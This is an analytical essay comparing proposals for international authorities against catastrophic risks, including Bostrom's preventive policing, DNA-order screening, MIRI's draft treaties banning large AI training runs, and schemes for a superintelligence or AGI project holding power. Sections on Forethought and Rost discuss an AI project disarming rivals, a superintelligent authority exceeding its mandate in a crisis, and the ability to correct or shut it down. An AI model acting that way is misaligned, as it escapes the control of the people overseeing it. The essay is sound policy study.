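Defenders of rapid technological progress have argued that a world surveillance state would increase the risk of catastrophe. Governments have come closer than any individual to killing on Bostrom's scale. The Mongol conquests may have killed a tenth of humanity, and the Khmer Rouge killed about a fifth of Cambodia's people. A government that had to prevent every attack forever would have to stay in power, which would give it a reason to crush its opponents and suppress any invention that might strengthen them. It would also need dangerous technologies, such as an AI system for watching everyone and perhaps a nuclear arsenal.

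These critics also point out that a government with the power to solve a problem may not use it well. Many governments could stop subsidizing fossil fuels but don't, because the subsidies please well-organized groups. A world government would have even more to give away, and each voter would have even less influence over it.

The argument from capture seems stronger than the one from history. The Mongols killed most of their victims in wars of conquest, which a world government might prevent, but nobody has shown how to keep such a powerful institution devoted to its original purpose. Bostrom's partial reply is that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one that frightened governments would start after a disaster, so building the system would not necessarily increase the total risk of tyranny.

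The same critics propose faster progress as the alternative. If every dangerous invention has an antidote, such as a vaccine for a new pathogen, then more research in more places makes it more likely that the antidote arrives first, or soon enough afterwards. Some weapons may have antidotes, but the critics assume that all do. An antidote can also arrive too late. Companies developed Covid-19 vaccines in under a year, a record, but millions of people died before they could get one.

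Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, object to the reasoning behind such plans. They mainly criticize the political scientist Nathan Sears, who wanted governments to treat humanity's survival as a security problem, much as they treat the nation's. They cite Bostrom's paper as the most dramatic example of where this can lead. They argue that a threat is direct and close, while a risk is only a possibility of future harm. Emergency powers against a threat can end when the threat does, but powers against risk have no such end point because there will always be another risk.

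They also ask who would speak for "humanity", and fear that a global security elite would pursue the interests of powerful countries in humanity's name. The Security Council's lists support them on both points, since emergency measures from 1999 and 2001 are still in force and five governments have a permanent veto. Bostrom's restriction to acts that almost everyone condemns answers part of the objection, because hardly anyone in any country wants a neighbour to release a plague, but it doesn't settle who decides which preparations count as the beginning of such an act. Hobson and Corry suggest no way to stop someone who is preparing such an act.

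### Checking DNA orders instead of people

A less intrusive approach is to control the few things an attacker must obtain. Someone who wants to build a virus from its published genetic sequence needs DNA, which many companies make to order. These companies can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Bostrom recommends such customer checks, along with background checks for staff in some laboratories. He would also prefer that a few closely monitored companies make DNA for everyone, so that people could not buy their own synthesis machines.

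The geneticist George Church had proposed stricter control of the machines themselves. According to Hughes, Church wanted each one to carry an electronic locator and be designed not to make dangerous pathogens. Manufacturers would sell the machines only to approved laboratories and register them with an international authority. An unregistered machine would be a violation in itself, as with uranium mines under the 1946 plan.

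Screening has not worked very well so far. In a 2023 test approved by the FBI, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported that AI design tools could rewrite the genes of known toxins so that screening software often missed them. The team helped fix the software, which then caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work.

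A filter that misses 3 percent lets through far more than one in 8,000, but it can be combined with other barriers. Three independent barriers that each stop 95 percent of attackers would together let through one in 8,000 (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05). These might be a check on DNA orders, a check on laboratory staff and the difficulty of growing and spreading a virus. Real barriers are less independent, because a trained virologist is better than most people at getting past all three. A patient attacker can also try again.

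Such measures also work only if a weapon requires something that suppliers can refuse to sell. They would be useless against Bostrom's bomb made of glass and metal, and Bostrom warns that their protection may be temporary. While they do work, the main gap is geographical. American screening rules have applied mainly to federally funded research, and a buyer rejected by suppliers in one country can try those in another. Closing that gap would require a binding rule, though not wearable cameras, for every company that sells DNA or the machines that make it.

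## Treaties and institutions proposed to stop dangerous AI development

Several recent proposals would control AI much as DNA screening controls pathogens, by restricting something developers have to buy. Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialized chips, which only a few companies can make. The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty that would ban the training of large new models worldwide, possibly for decades. Like the Security Council's resolution 1540, it would regulate individuals through their states, but it would give international inspectors a much larger role.

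*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is available online and accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They argue that if anyone used present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, it would kill everyone. The drafters admit that they are not experts in international law and that many of their numbers are guesses.

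In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal that would put the United States and China in charge. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls catastrophe "the most likely outcome" if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. Many experts think the risk is much lower. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify halting development, since governments regulate nuclear plants strictly over far smaller risks.

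*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide moratorium on computing above a fixed threshold, drawing on the treaties against nuclear and chemical weapons.

### What developers could no longer do

Both MIRI drafts measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses, because nobody can reliably predict before training what a model will be able to do.

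| Operations used | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Fewer than 10^22 | No oversight |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Advance report to the international body, which can monitor or stop the training |
| More than 10^24 | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10^23 to modify an existing model | Banned, with the same possible exceptions |

The general ban starts at a tenth of the training compute at which the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumed systemic risk. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the ban's threshold. People could keep using those models but could not substantially retrain them.

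Article II treats any unauthorized development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. The American consultants of 1946 had likewise wanted to forbid an operation regardless of its motive. Article II's definition spares inspectors from arguing about intentions, but it also prevents developers from defending themselves by proving they had a different aim.

Under the book's draft, a training run in the middle range counts as approved if the international body doesn't respond within 30 days. But the body can extend this period any number of times, and can refuse a run if it gets too little access to the data. The system is in effect a licence, although the drafters' notes describe it as reporting without approval. The US–China version explicitly requires a licence. An American and a Chinese inspector must both be at the site and approve the training in writing, and the developer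 may use only techniques on an official list.

The chip rules support the limits on training. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips would have to keep their chips in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. That many chips running continuously would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24.

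### An engineer with 40 unregistered chips

An engineer in a member state who keeps 40 H100s in a rented warehouse would exceed the limit set by the international body. The treaty binds only his government, so his duty to register the chips comes from national law. The government must find every such cluster within 120 days, move the chips into monitored facilities and send the international body a register, updated every 90 days.

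If the engineer tells nobody, national authorities have to find him. Satellites can spot data centres with more than 10,000 chips, but 40 chips use only about as much electricity as 40 American homes. The police would rely on sales records, interviews with technicians, informers and perhaps officers posing as chip dealers. The treaty sets a limit of 120 days, but the MIRI researchers' own timetable allows two years to find all clusters of 16 to 100 chips. By their figures, 40 chips could perform 10^24 operations in about 290 days, so the engineer might finish a forbidden model well before the police were due to find him. This would matter little at first, because the model would use less computing than some that anyone can already download, but it would matter more if training methods improved.

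National police would search the warehouse under national law, and international inspectors could accompany them. The engineer's protection against an unreasonable search would therefore depend on his country's constitution. Under the Clark–Sohn plan, by contrast, a UN court would have had to authorize the search of an undeclared site.

The state would then move the chips to a monitored facility, where the engineer could still own them and use them remotely. The international body would have close to direct jurisdiction at the facility. It would choose the cameras and other monitoring methods, could order a pause in a training run, and could require chips to stay off if it couldn't verify their use. The US–China version would also allow devices that let its governing council disable chips remotely.

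Under the treaty drafted in *An International Agreement*, national agencies would penalize forbidden research under national law. The treaty requires only that the penalties be proportionate and strong enough to deter. A footnote suggests that governments might extend the Rome Statute's crimes against humanity to include deliberate attempts to build superintelligence. The International Criminal Court could then try the researchers responsible, but the draft gives no international court this power.

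If the government protects the engineer, another member can request an inspection of the warehouse. Once the treaty's council approves the request, the government has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. In the US–China version, the inspected state has a say in choosing the inspectors, and until they enter, officials from another member may search people and vehicles leaving the site.

The treaty's last resort is a "Protective Action", in which any member state with credible evidence could sabotage the engineer's chips, seize them or bomb the warehouse. That state should normally try sanctions first and must limit harm to civilians where practical. The council would review the attack only afterwards. Hamilton wanted courts to replace armies, but under this treaty a foreign air force could act before any judge had heard the case. Members would promise not to treat such an attack as aggression,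 though a nuclear-armed country outside the treaty would not be bound by that promise.

### The limits in the two versions

| | The book's draft | The US–China version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governing council | The five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected states | Initially the United States and China |
| Role of other members | One vote each in a yearly conference, which elects the ten and adopts the budget | Recommendations, and discussions by invitation |
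| Inspection of a suspected site | Majority of the council | Both governments must agree |
| Urgent change to the technical limits | The agency's director alone for 30 days, then a council majority | The director alone for 30 days, then both governments |
| Amendment of the treaty | Any member can block it | Both governments can adopt it without the others |
| Withdrawal | 12 months' notice | 12 months' notice |

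The book's draft gives no great power a veto over inspections, and Baruch wanted roughly the same rule for punishing atomic violations. In the US–China version, each government can veto a surprise inspection on its own territory. The MIRI researchers rely on other ways to catch violations, including permanent monitoring of declared sites, informers and each side's own intelligence service. The two governments probably wouldn't sign without the veto, but it protects the two states most able to build superintelligence.

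Other countries have much less protection. The United States and China could add new duties to the treaty without any other member's consent. They would also receive everything the technical staff learned, including information about training runs in other countries. The book's draft requires the agency to keep such information to itself unless a run violates the treaty. A French or Indian company would have good reason to prefer that rule, since its strongest competitors are American and Chinese.

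The time limit on urgent changes is a useful protection. If the director lowers the limit from 16 chips to 8, someone who owns 10 chips is over it, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. By contrast, a single permanent member of the Security Council can keep resolution 1540 in force by vetoing its repeal. Neither MIRI draft stops the director from issuing the same change again, although the council can dismiss a director who abuses the power.

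The treaty as a whole has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the ban, such as a research field with a years-long record of making AI systems do what people intend. The treaty's articles do not include these conditions and provide only for a review every three years. A state may leave only after handing over or disabling its large clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making such chips. Other countries could still attack it afterwards if it seemed to be building superintelligence. A state would therefore gain little from the right to leave, which the Clark–Sohn plan did not include.

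Both versions of the treaty cover military data centres, unlike the EU's AI Act, which exempts military AI. Inspectors could use less intrusive methods at these sites, but would still have to check that nobody was training a forbidden model. Including military sites closes a large loophole, but makes the treaty much harder for governments to accept.

The US–China version protects informers more than any other individuals. Members must shield them and their families from retaliation and offer them asylum, and secrecy contracts can't stop them from reporting. Researchers can ask the technical body to clarify what is forbidden. But engineers have no international court to appeal to, and voters choose the system's officials only indirectly, through their national governments. The council that approves inspections also decides whether a state has broken the rules and reviews attacks by its own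 members. Governments could add a court to a final treaty, but so far the powers are worked out in much more detail than the rights of the people affected.

### Policing research

The treaty's most intrusive part would ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips. Governments could not fund, teach or publish the prohibited research, or let anyone in their territory carry it out. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

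Governments could check on one another by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing American and Chinese auditors inside companies. The MIRI researchers estimate that about 5,000 people do technical work at the leading AI companies and that perhaps hundreds of them are essential. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have the basic skills.

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they propose it mainly because the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. Sixteen unmonitored chips would now need two years to train a model using 10^24 operations. After three more years of such progress, they could train an equally capable model in about four weeks. Without restrictions on research, governments would have to monitor ever smaller groups of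 chips and eventually home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

They add that progress sometimes comes in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. An entirely different approach to AI might need very few chips.

This shows that limits on chips would not last without limits on research. Limits on research are also the weakest part of the plan, because a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach in secret. Finding them would take much closer surveillance than interviewing well-known researchers. The American precedents are not very reassuring either. Since 1946, US law has treated some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a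 magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb but dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the law violates free speech.

The larger objection is that governments could use registers of chips and researchers to oppress people. Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty creates this risk but argue that the present course is more dangerous, because if a company learned to control a superintelligence, one to ten people might end up with more power than any government has had. Scher and colleagues propose to reduce the risk of abuse through narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries.

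The comparison is fair if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon. If developers can control it, a few people may rule everyone, and if they can't, everyone may die. An intrusive agency is better than either outcome. But someone who thinks superintelligence is a century away, or impossible, would be accepting the agency's dangers for very little benefit. The proposed remedies are sound but vague. Control by two governments, one of them a one-party state, is also a weak form of control by several countries.

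Delay could make the system more intrusive. The MIRI researchers designed it mainly to stop training, because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to advance AI research much on their own. They warn that once models can, governments will also have to monitor what people use them for. Models have become much more capable since then, so a treaty signed now would probably need some of that monitoring.

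### Certifying states, or founding an authority

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a lighter system in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organization would certify states rather than firms, checking that each state regulates civilian AI to an agreed standard. Certified states would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified states, and could stop selling those states AI chips. Aviation has a similar system, in which an international agency audits how well each state oversees its airlines.

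Under certification, the engineer with 40 chips would never meet an international inspector. If his government ignored him and others like him, it could lose its certificate, and every exporter in the country might suffer. Streit complained that sanctions likewise punish people who did nothing wrong. But enforcing a trade penalty doesn't require an army, and the European Commission's power over foreign AI companies also comes from their wish to sell in Europe. Certification could work well against ordinary carelessness. It would do less about a military programme, which the proposal does not cover, or about a single model that might kill people everywhere.

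Rufo Guerreschi, who leads the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, wants a stronger authority. States would call a constituent assembly to write its charter, much as delegates wrote the American Constitution in Philadelphia in 1787, rather than negotiate an ordinary treaty. The authority would have only the powers that nobody else could reliably hold.

An assembly might avoid the usual problem with treaty conferences, where one government can weaken the text by refusing to sign. But governments would still have to ratify the charter, and the United States or China could stay away. Guerreschi's test for the authority's powers is sensible, but it would justify expanding them as dangerous AI became cheaper to build, because national governments could reliably control less of it. Someone other than the authority would therefore have to apply the test.

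### When an AI project becomes the government

A world authority might also arise without any charter. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note, considers what could happen after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. The argument runs as follows:

1. The first project to succeed must decide whose instructions its AI follows. The obvious answer is the project's own governing board.
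2. If the AI speeds up research enough, it soon leads to superintelligence.
3. The project could then automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm its rivals and stop anyone else from catching up.
4. It would therefore decide what happened to the world, even if it chose to give its power away.

How likely an AI project is to end up ruling the world depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid progress lasts and how much of it takes place inside that one project. Forethought thinks nobody can dismiss the possibility. A private company is the least likely to do so, because its own government could see what was happening and take over the project. Other countries might restrain a government's project by threatening war or refusing to supply parts for chips.

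The note tentatively suggests several limits. Governments, rather than a company, should run the project, and several democracies should share control so that the others can resist if one turns authoritarian. Each should have a fixed share of the votes, because one vote per person would let a country gain power by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens, and one vote per country would give small states far too much influence. Countries outside the project should receive large benefits and credible promises that it will respect their sovereignty.

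Forethought's argument against including every country is its most debatable. Forethought measures representation in factors of ten. Going from one ruler to a hundred million voters is eight such steps, while going from several hundred million voters to all 8 billion people is only about one more. Leaving out most of humanity is a small loss by this measure, but the people left out would surely disagree. Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be good, compared with 31 percent in the countries likely to join. This difference is a reason for caution about including every country, but 31 percent is still high enough to be a concern.

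The founders would also agree to renegotiate the arrangement after a fixed number of years, as the members of the satellite organization Intelsat did. Intelsat's American member held most of the votes at first, and the other members pressed for new terms partly to reduce its power. They could bargain because a worldwide satellite network required their cooperation. A project that could disarm every army would need nobody's cooperation and could refuse to renegotiate. The other governments would therefore need some physical control over the AI before the renegotiation date, such as the ability to switch it off.

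### If a superintelligence held the office

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks whether a superintelligence could itself be a legitimate authority with limited powers. In this thought experiment, a constitution restricts the superintelligence to a task such as checking treaty compliance. Human institutions keep all other powers, can suspend or dissolve it, and must regularly renew its mandate. Rost also assumes that it tries to do its job, but still finds structural failures on four of six dimensions.

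| Dimension | What people need | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legitimacy | To be able to understand and judge the reasons for its decisions | Structural failure that requires new political theory |
| Non-domination | To be able to contest its power effectively | Structural failure that requires new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | To keep powers that lower levels can exercise | Structural failure that better design might fix |
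| Resilience | Government that survives if the authority breaks down | Structural failure that better design might fix |
| Accountability | Explanations, and penalties for bad performance | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | To be able to correct it or shut it down | Depends on technical progress |

If a central bank explains itself poorly, legislators can still see whether prices are stable and replace its governor, so one check makes up for another. With a superintelligence, according to this argument, people need to be able to judge its decisions whether they are accepting its reasons, holding it to account or contesting its power. If they can't, all these checks fail together.

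Rost also describes three ways a limited mandate could grow. Legislatures might hand over more tasks because the authority does them well. The authority might exceed its mandate in a crisis and get approval afterwards. The boundaries between tasks might be too vague to enforce. All three can happen with human institutions too, but they are harder to resist when the authority is better at almost everything.

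One objection is that democratic standards are bound to reject a ruler whom nobody can understand. Rost replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions, so they are not rigged. This only partly answers the objection, because a superintelligence may still be certain to fail a test that a central bank can pass. The work is more valuable as a guide to design. Rost suggests using several AI systems that check one another and restricting them to tasks whose results people can judge for themselves.

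### Where governments stood in late 2026

No government is close to adopting either MIRI draft. In September 2026 the United States saw no need for global controls, while China was open to international oversight within the United Nations, according to *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026). Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, welcomed calls at the UN for pacing and coordination but asked for practical solutions.

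That same month, President Donald Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed to open a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the talks would begin by November.

After meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave one detail, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) noted that China's account of the meeting added little. A few days earlier, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, had warned that AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival,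 but it did not call for slowing AI development.

These steps resemble the start of a six-stage path that the MIRI researchers sketched. The path begins with joint declarations by the two leaders and promises not to use AI for certain purposes. Chip monitoring and limits on training come in the third stage, after the governments have exchanged information and warned each other about large training runs. The steps Trump and Xi had announced by early December would not require anyone to register a chip.

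## How well the limits hold up across the cases

Half of the authorities in the table below have not been put into practice. The other half operate today, but none of them can arrest anybody. This count includes the European Commission twice because its nuclear and AI powers differ so much.

| Authority | Whom it binds | What it forbids, and who can add to the list | Who can search, fine, arrest or jail | Who can stop it |
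| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1946 atomic authority (proposal) | States, companies and people | Dangerous atomic work outside the authority; the planners never settled who could change the list | Its own inspectors search, sometimes with a warrant; no court or police | Governments and UN bodies, by means left for later |
| Clark–Sohn plan (proposal) | States and people | National armies and major weapons; nations ratify any addition | UN inspectors, courts and a small police force, then a UN army | The Assembly, and judges whom the Assembly elects |
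| European Commission, nuclear material | Companies and other holders | Undeclared uses of the material; all member states must agree to amend the treaty | Commission inspectors search and the Commission imposes sanctions; states supply any force | The EU's Court of Justice |
| European Commission, AI models | Companies | Breaches of duties on testing and safety; Parliament and the Council can add duties | The Commission tests models and fines companies | The Court of Justice; Parliament, by dismissing the whole Commission |
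| UN Security Council | States, which must act against people | Support for listed people, and private weapons of mass destruction; the Council adds names and rules | National authorities | Its own members; outside courts, within their territory |
| International Criminal Court | People | Four crimes; member states can amend the statute | Its judges pass sentence; national police arrest | Its appeal judges, its member states and, for a year at a time, the Security Council |
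| Bostrom's preventive policing (thought experiment) | Everyone, through states | Preparations for mass destruction; nobody in particular defines them | National police, with constant surveillance | Possibly several parties whose permission it needs; no court |
| MIRI's AI treaties (drafts) | States, which must bind developers | Large training runs and some research; the director and council can tighten the limits | National police with foreign inspectors; as a last resort, member states' armed forces | The governing council |

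### State sovereignty

If a government refuses to let anyone close a laboratory on its territory, a world authority can stop the laboratory's director only if it can overpower that government's police, and perhaps its army. A force that strong could also be used for other purposes. If the authority lacks such a force, the director has a refuge, and other people with the same plans can move there.

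Unlike Clark and Sohn, who accepted the danger of an overpowering force, the states behind today's authorities have accepted that some people can take refuge from those authorities. The International Criminal Court, for example, leaves a case to any country that genuinely prosecutes it, but it can't reach a suspect whose country merely shelters him.

Article 2(7) of the UN Charter, quoted in Yacoub's *A World Government* (2018), bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, but makes an exception for enforcement measures against threats to peace. The Security Council decides what counts as such a threat, so a state's sovereignty is secure against the Council only if the state or an ally has a veto. Yacoub complains that governments have turned sovereignty from a legal protection into an excuse for ignoring the UN. Both uses rely on the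 same rule, so it would be hard to stop governments from using it as an excuse without weakening the protection.

The harm a refuge does depends on the weapon. AI chips and uranium are scarce enough for other countries to withhold or track, but a laboratory that grows a pathogen needs much less from abroad. Preserving state sovereignty is therefore most dangerous when a weapon can be made without scarce inputs.

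### Yunker's federation with a way out

*New Thinking on an Old Dream* (Yunker, 2015) proposes a Federal Union of Democratic Nations designed to avoid an overpowering centre. The Union would have its own taxes, laws and courts, and a nuclear-armed force about the size of France's or Britain's. Any member could withdraw whenever it liked. Members could also keep whatever weapons they thought necessary, including nuclear ones, so that nobody could force them to stay.

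Yunker, an economist, objects that most world-government plans of the 1940s and 1950s would have let poor countries dominate the legislature while disarming every member and forbidding any to leave. If the majority then taxed the rich countries heavily, those countries would have no lawful way to leave and no army. Clark and Sohn had argued for disarmament because they thought no practicable world police force could deal with a revolt if nations kept even a tenth of their 1960 armaments.

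Yunker's legislature would have about 200 elected representatives, and each law would need two majorities, possibly of 60 percent each. One count would weight each representative's vote by her district's population, and the other by the revenue the federation received from the district. In a hypothetical case, rich districts have 20 percent of the people and supply 70 percent of the revenue.

| Proposed law | Support in rich districts | Support in poor districts | Votes by population | Votes by revenue | Result |
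| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heavy tax on rich countries to pay benefits in poor ones | 10% | 100% | 82% | 37% | Fails |
| Licences for all pathogen laboratories | 75% | 50% | 55% | 67.5% | Fails |
| The same licences, with money to help poor countries comply | 75% | 60% | 63% | 70.5% | Passes |

The rule blocks the tax, as Yunker intended, and it makes rich countries bargain for the licences. It also lets districts that supply just over 40 percent of the revenue block any law, and in this example they might have less than 12 percent of the people. Voluntary contributions count as revenue too, so a rich country could buy extra voting weight.

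Such a federation would be hard to turn into a tyranny, but it could do little about the laboratory sheltered by its government. The government could leave the federation, keep its army and let the work go on. Yunker admits that his limits would make the federation less effective at first, and expects it to build trust over many decades. That timetable is sensible for reducing poverty, his other main aim, but someone might develop a dangerous weapon sooner.

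He also expects a successful federation to attract the countries that stay out, and gives Britain's entry into the European Union as an example. Britain left five years after he published this, which weakens his point about attraction but supports his view that a large member can leave a union without a war.

### Cheneval's authority for nuclear weapons alone

Cheneval (2024), in *Nuclear Weapons Under Supranational Authority*, proposes a supranational authority with complete control over nuclear weapons and no other powers of government. States would hand over all their nuclear warheads, along with weapons research and the enrichment of uranium for bombs. The authority would store the warheads disarmed and could arm them only for tests in outer space. An independent body would inspect everything the authority did.

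Cheneval, a philosopher in Zurich, prefers this to abolishing the weapons. He argues that people can't unlearn how to build them and that humanity might one day need one to deflect an asteroid. His model is the Schuman Plan of 1950, which put French and German coal and steel under a common High Authority so that neither country could easily arm for another war.

An authority with the world's only nuclear weapons could blackmail everyone. Cheneval replies that the authority would have few other resources, that many states would supervise it, and that nobody can suddenly launch a stored warhead. This is a good answer to the risk of a plot by a few officials, but a weaker one if most of the supervising governments support the misuse.

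Cheneval is more troubled by the loss of deterrence. The nuclear powers have avoided full-scale war with each other since 1945, probably in part because they feared escalation. Without their own warheads, they might again think a conventional war worth the risk. Cheneval answers that states would hand over their weapons only if relations between them had already become much more civilized. This may be true, but it makes the authority he proposes more a result of peace than a cause of it. The Schuman Plan was also an easier bargain, because West Germany in 1950 was still under Allied occupation and had no army to give up.

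A government that hid ten working warheads could threaten an authority whose own warheads were disassembled. The plan would not work for pathogens, because no authority could collect every dangerous pathogen, or everything needed to make one, in a guarded store.

### Elections

If the whole world joined Yunker's federation, each of its 200 representatives would have about 40 million constituents. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* argues that voters would pay very little attention to such a legislature. A single vote almost never decides an election, so most people sensibly spend their time on things other than politics. Many Americans can't name the three branches of their own government, and they would know even less about policies for Africa or China. The problem would be smaller for an authority with one task than for a full world government, although the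 task might be too technical for most voters to follow.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also values "foot voting", which means moving to a country with better policies. Nobody could move away from a world government. If a world authority regulated only dangerous laboratories, people could still emigrate for nearly all the usual reasons, such as taxes, jobs and religious freedom. But a biologist who thought its rules were foolish couldn't escape them by moving, and her vote would be one among billions.

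Any scheme for weighting votes, whether by population, wealth or state, determines in advance who will usually win, and elections reassure only people who expect to be on the winning side reasonably often. During the Cold War, each side expected the other to win. Yunker quotes the American theorist Kenneth Waltz, who warned that nations that attempted world government might end up "living a life worse than death". He also quotes the Soviet writer E. A. Korovin, who suspected that supporters of a world parliament wanted a majority that could dictate to everybody else.

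Many member governments would not hold free elections. Excluding them would create places where people could escape the authority's rules, but admitting them would let them choose representatives whom their people could not replace. Yunker would admit countries such as China if they promised to become democratic, with no deadline. China has about 17 percent of the world's people, so if laws needed support from representatives of 60 percent of the world's population, it could block any law with allies who represented about another 23 percent. Once a country had joined, it might also do little to keep its promise.

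Secrecy is a harder problem, because better elections would not solve it. To prove that a raid on a laboratory was necessary, an authority might have to publish what the scientists were making and how, which could teach someone else to do it. Voters would see the authority's cost, the laboratories it closed and any disaster its inspectors failed to prevent, but they could not easily tell whether ten years without an attack meant that the authority was excellent or that nobody had needed it.

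Elected legislators could read the secret files on the public's behalf, as some do for intelligence agencies. This would help, but voters would have to trust the legislators, who would depend on the authority's own staff to explain the evidence. Elections are therefore more useful for deciding an authority's budget and general rules, which everyone can read, than for checking what it does to a particular person.

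### Separation of powers

Courts have restrained supranational bodies mainly where those bodies depended on others for help, as the Security Council did in the Kadi case. The Commission obeys the Court of Justice partly because it needs national courts and officials to carry out its decisions. But the more an authority relies on national police, the more easily a government can shelter someone from it. To have powerful judges and stop governments from sheltering people, an authority needs its own police, who must be willing to obey the judges, and a charter can't guarantee that they will.

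Emergencies weaken courts further. If a pathogen might leave a laboratory tonight, inspectors can't wait a week for a hearing. Euratom's rule, which lets urgent inspections go ahead and has a judge review them straight afterwards, seems about right for this. It would help much less if the urgent measure were bombing a warehouse, because no later judgment could undo the damage.

The Cato Institute warns that constitutional safeguards "routinely buckle and break" in a crisis, and notes that central governments in the United States, Canada and Australia have grown steadily stronger. An expiry date, like the one on urgent changes in the MIRI drafts, helps because someone has to argue for renewing the power after people have calmed down.

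Scope creep is usually lawful and often has a sensible purpose, as it did at Euratom and the AI Office, so judges are a poor defence against it. Requiring every member to approve an expansion is a stronger barrier, but a single member could then block a necessary response to a new weapon.

Separate branches offer little protection if one movement captures all of them. In Yunker's federation, voters would elect five of the 25 judges every five years. A movement could win a majority in the legislature at one election but would need to win three to control the court, with ten years between the first and the last. The delay gives its opponents time to organize. But the same public elects both branches, so a movement that stays popular for ten years would control both. The European Union's branches are harder for one movement to capture because national governments appoint the judges, while voters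 elect the Parliament.

Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, has suggested dividing control of the weapons themselves. An interview with him, *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future* (2016), describes a global agency that would hold part of the launch codes for each country's nuclear missiles and release its part only under agreed conditions. The country could not fire without the agency, which would have no missiles of its own, so neither would have to trust the other's intentions. But a country able to build a missile could probably, given time, replace the lock that requires the agency's codes.

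### The objections of Kant, Niebuhr and Caplan

Kant feared that a world government would be both too strong and too weak. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, and that a universal despotism would end in "the graveyard of freedom". He was objecting to a single monarch ruling all nations. A world republic remained his ideal, but under existing conditions he preferred a federation of free republics with no state-like power over its members.

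His point about distance is weaker now that an inspector can reach most of the world within a day or two. His point about freedom applies best to a government with every kind of power. It applies much less to an agency that only licenses uranium mines, as long as the agency's powers don't expand.

The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr doubted that nations would accept a common government. Niebuhr (1942) contrasted idealists, who wanted a single global government after the war, with realists, who did not believe it possible. Moore (2020), in *Niebuhr on the UN, Globalization, and the Potential for National Transcendence*, writes that Niebuhr strongly supported the United Nations but did not expect nations to give up their interests for a higher good. He therefore valued the veto, which lets the great powers cooperate where they agree and stops the UN where they don't. The veto can protect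 the guilty, as Baruch complained, but Niebuhr thought it also kept the UN from outvoting a country that could respond with war.

World federalists reply that people with deep differences already live under common governments. Yunker mentions Switzerland's three languages and India's religious minorities, and argues that differences are a reason to have a government, because it can control the conflicts they cause. These examples show that diversity doesn't rule out a union, but they are weaker evidence that nuclear-armed rivals would form one, since neither country began as a union of such rivals.

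The economist Bryan Caplan makes the most specific argument about tyranny. In a draft book chapter that he quoted on Econlib (2005), he noted that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Hitler lost a war, and the Soviet Union and China relaxed after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan thinks succession is the crucial problem for such regimes. If a regime isolates its future leaders from the outside world, it falls behind its rivals, but if it lets them learn from freer countries, they may lose faith in the system. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals, so it could isolate its future leaders without falling behind and might last indefinitely.

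In another Econlib piece (2008), Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand. He worried that exaggerated fears of doomsday might lead people to create one. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of the problem, calls the path to such a regime a series of unlikely steps, since the regime would have to dominate much of the world and then entrench itself.

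Federalists have traditionally answered that nuclear war without a world government is much more likely than tyranny under one. Yunker considers the movement's failure during the Cold War sufficient proof that this argument does not persuade people. The argument could still be correct, but it depends on probabilities that nobody knew.

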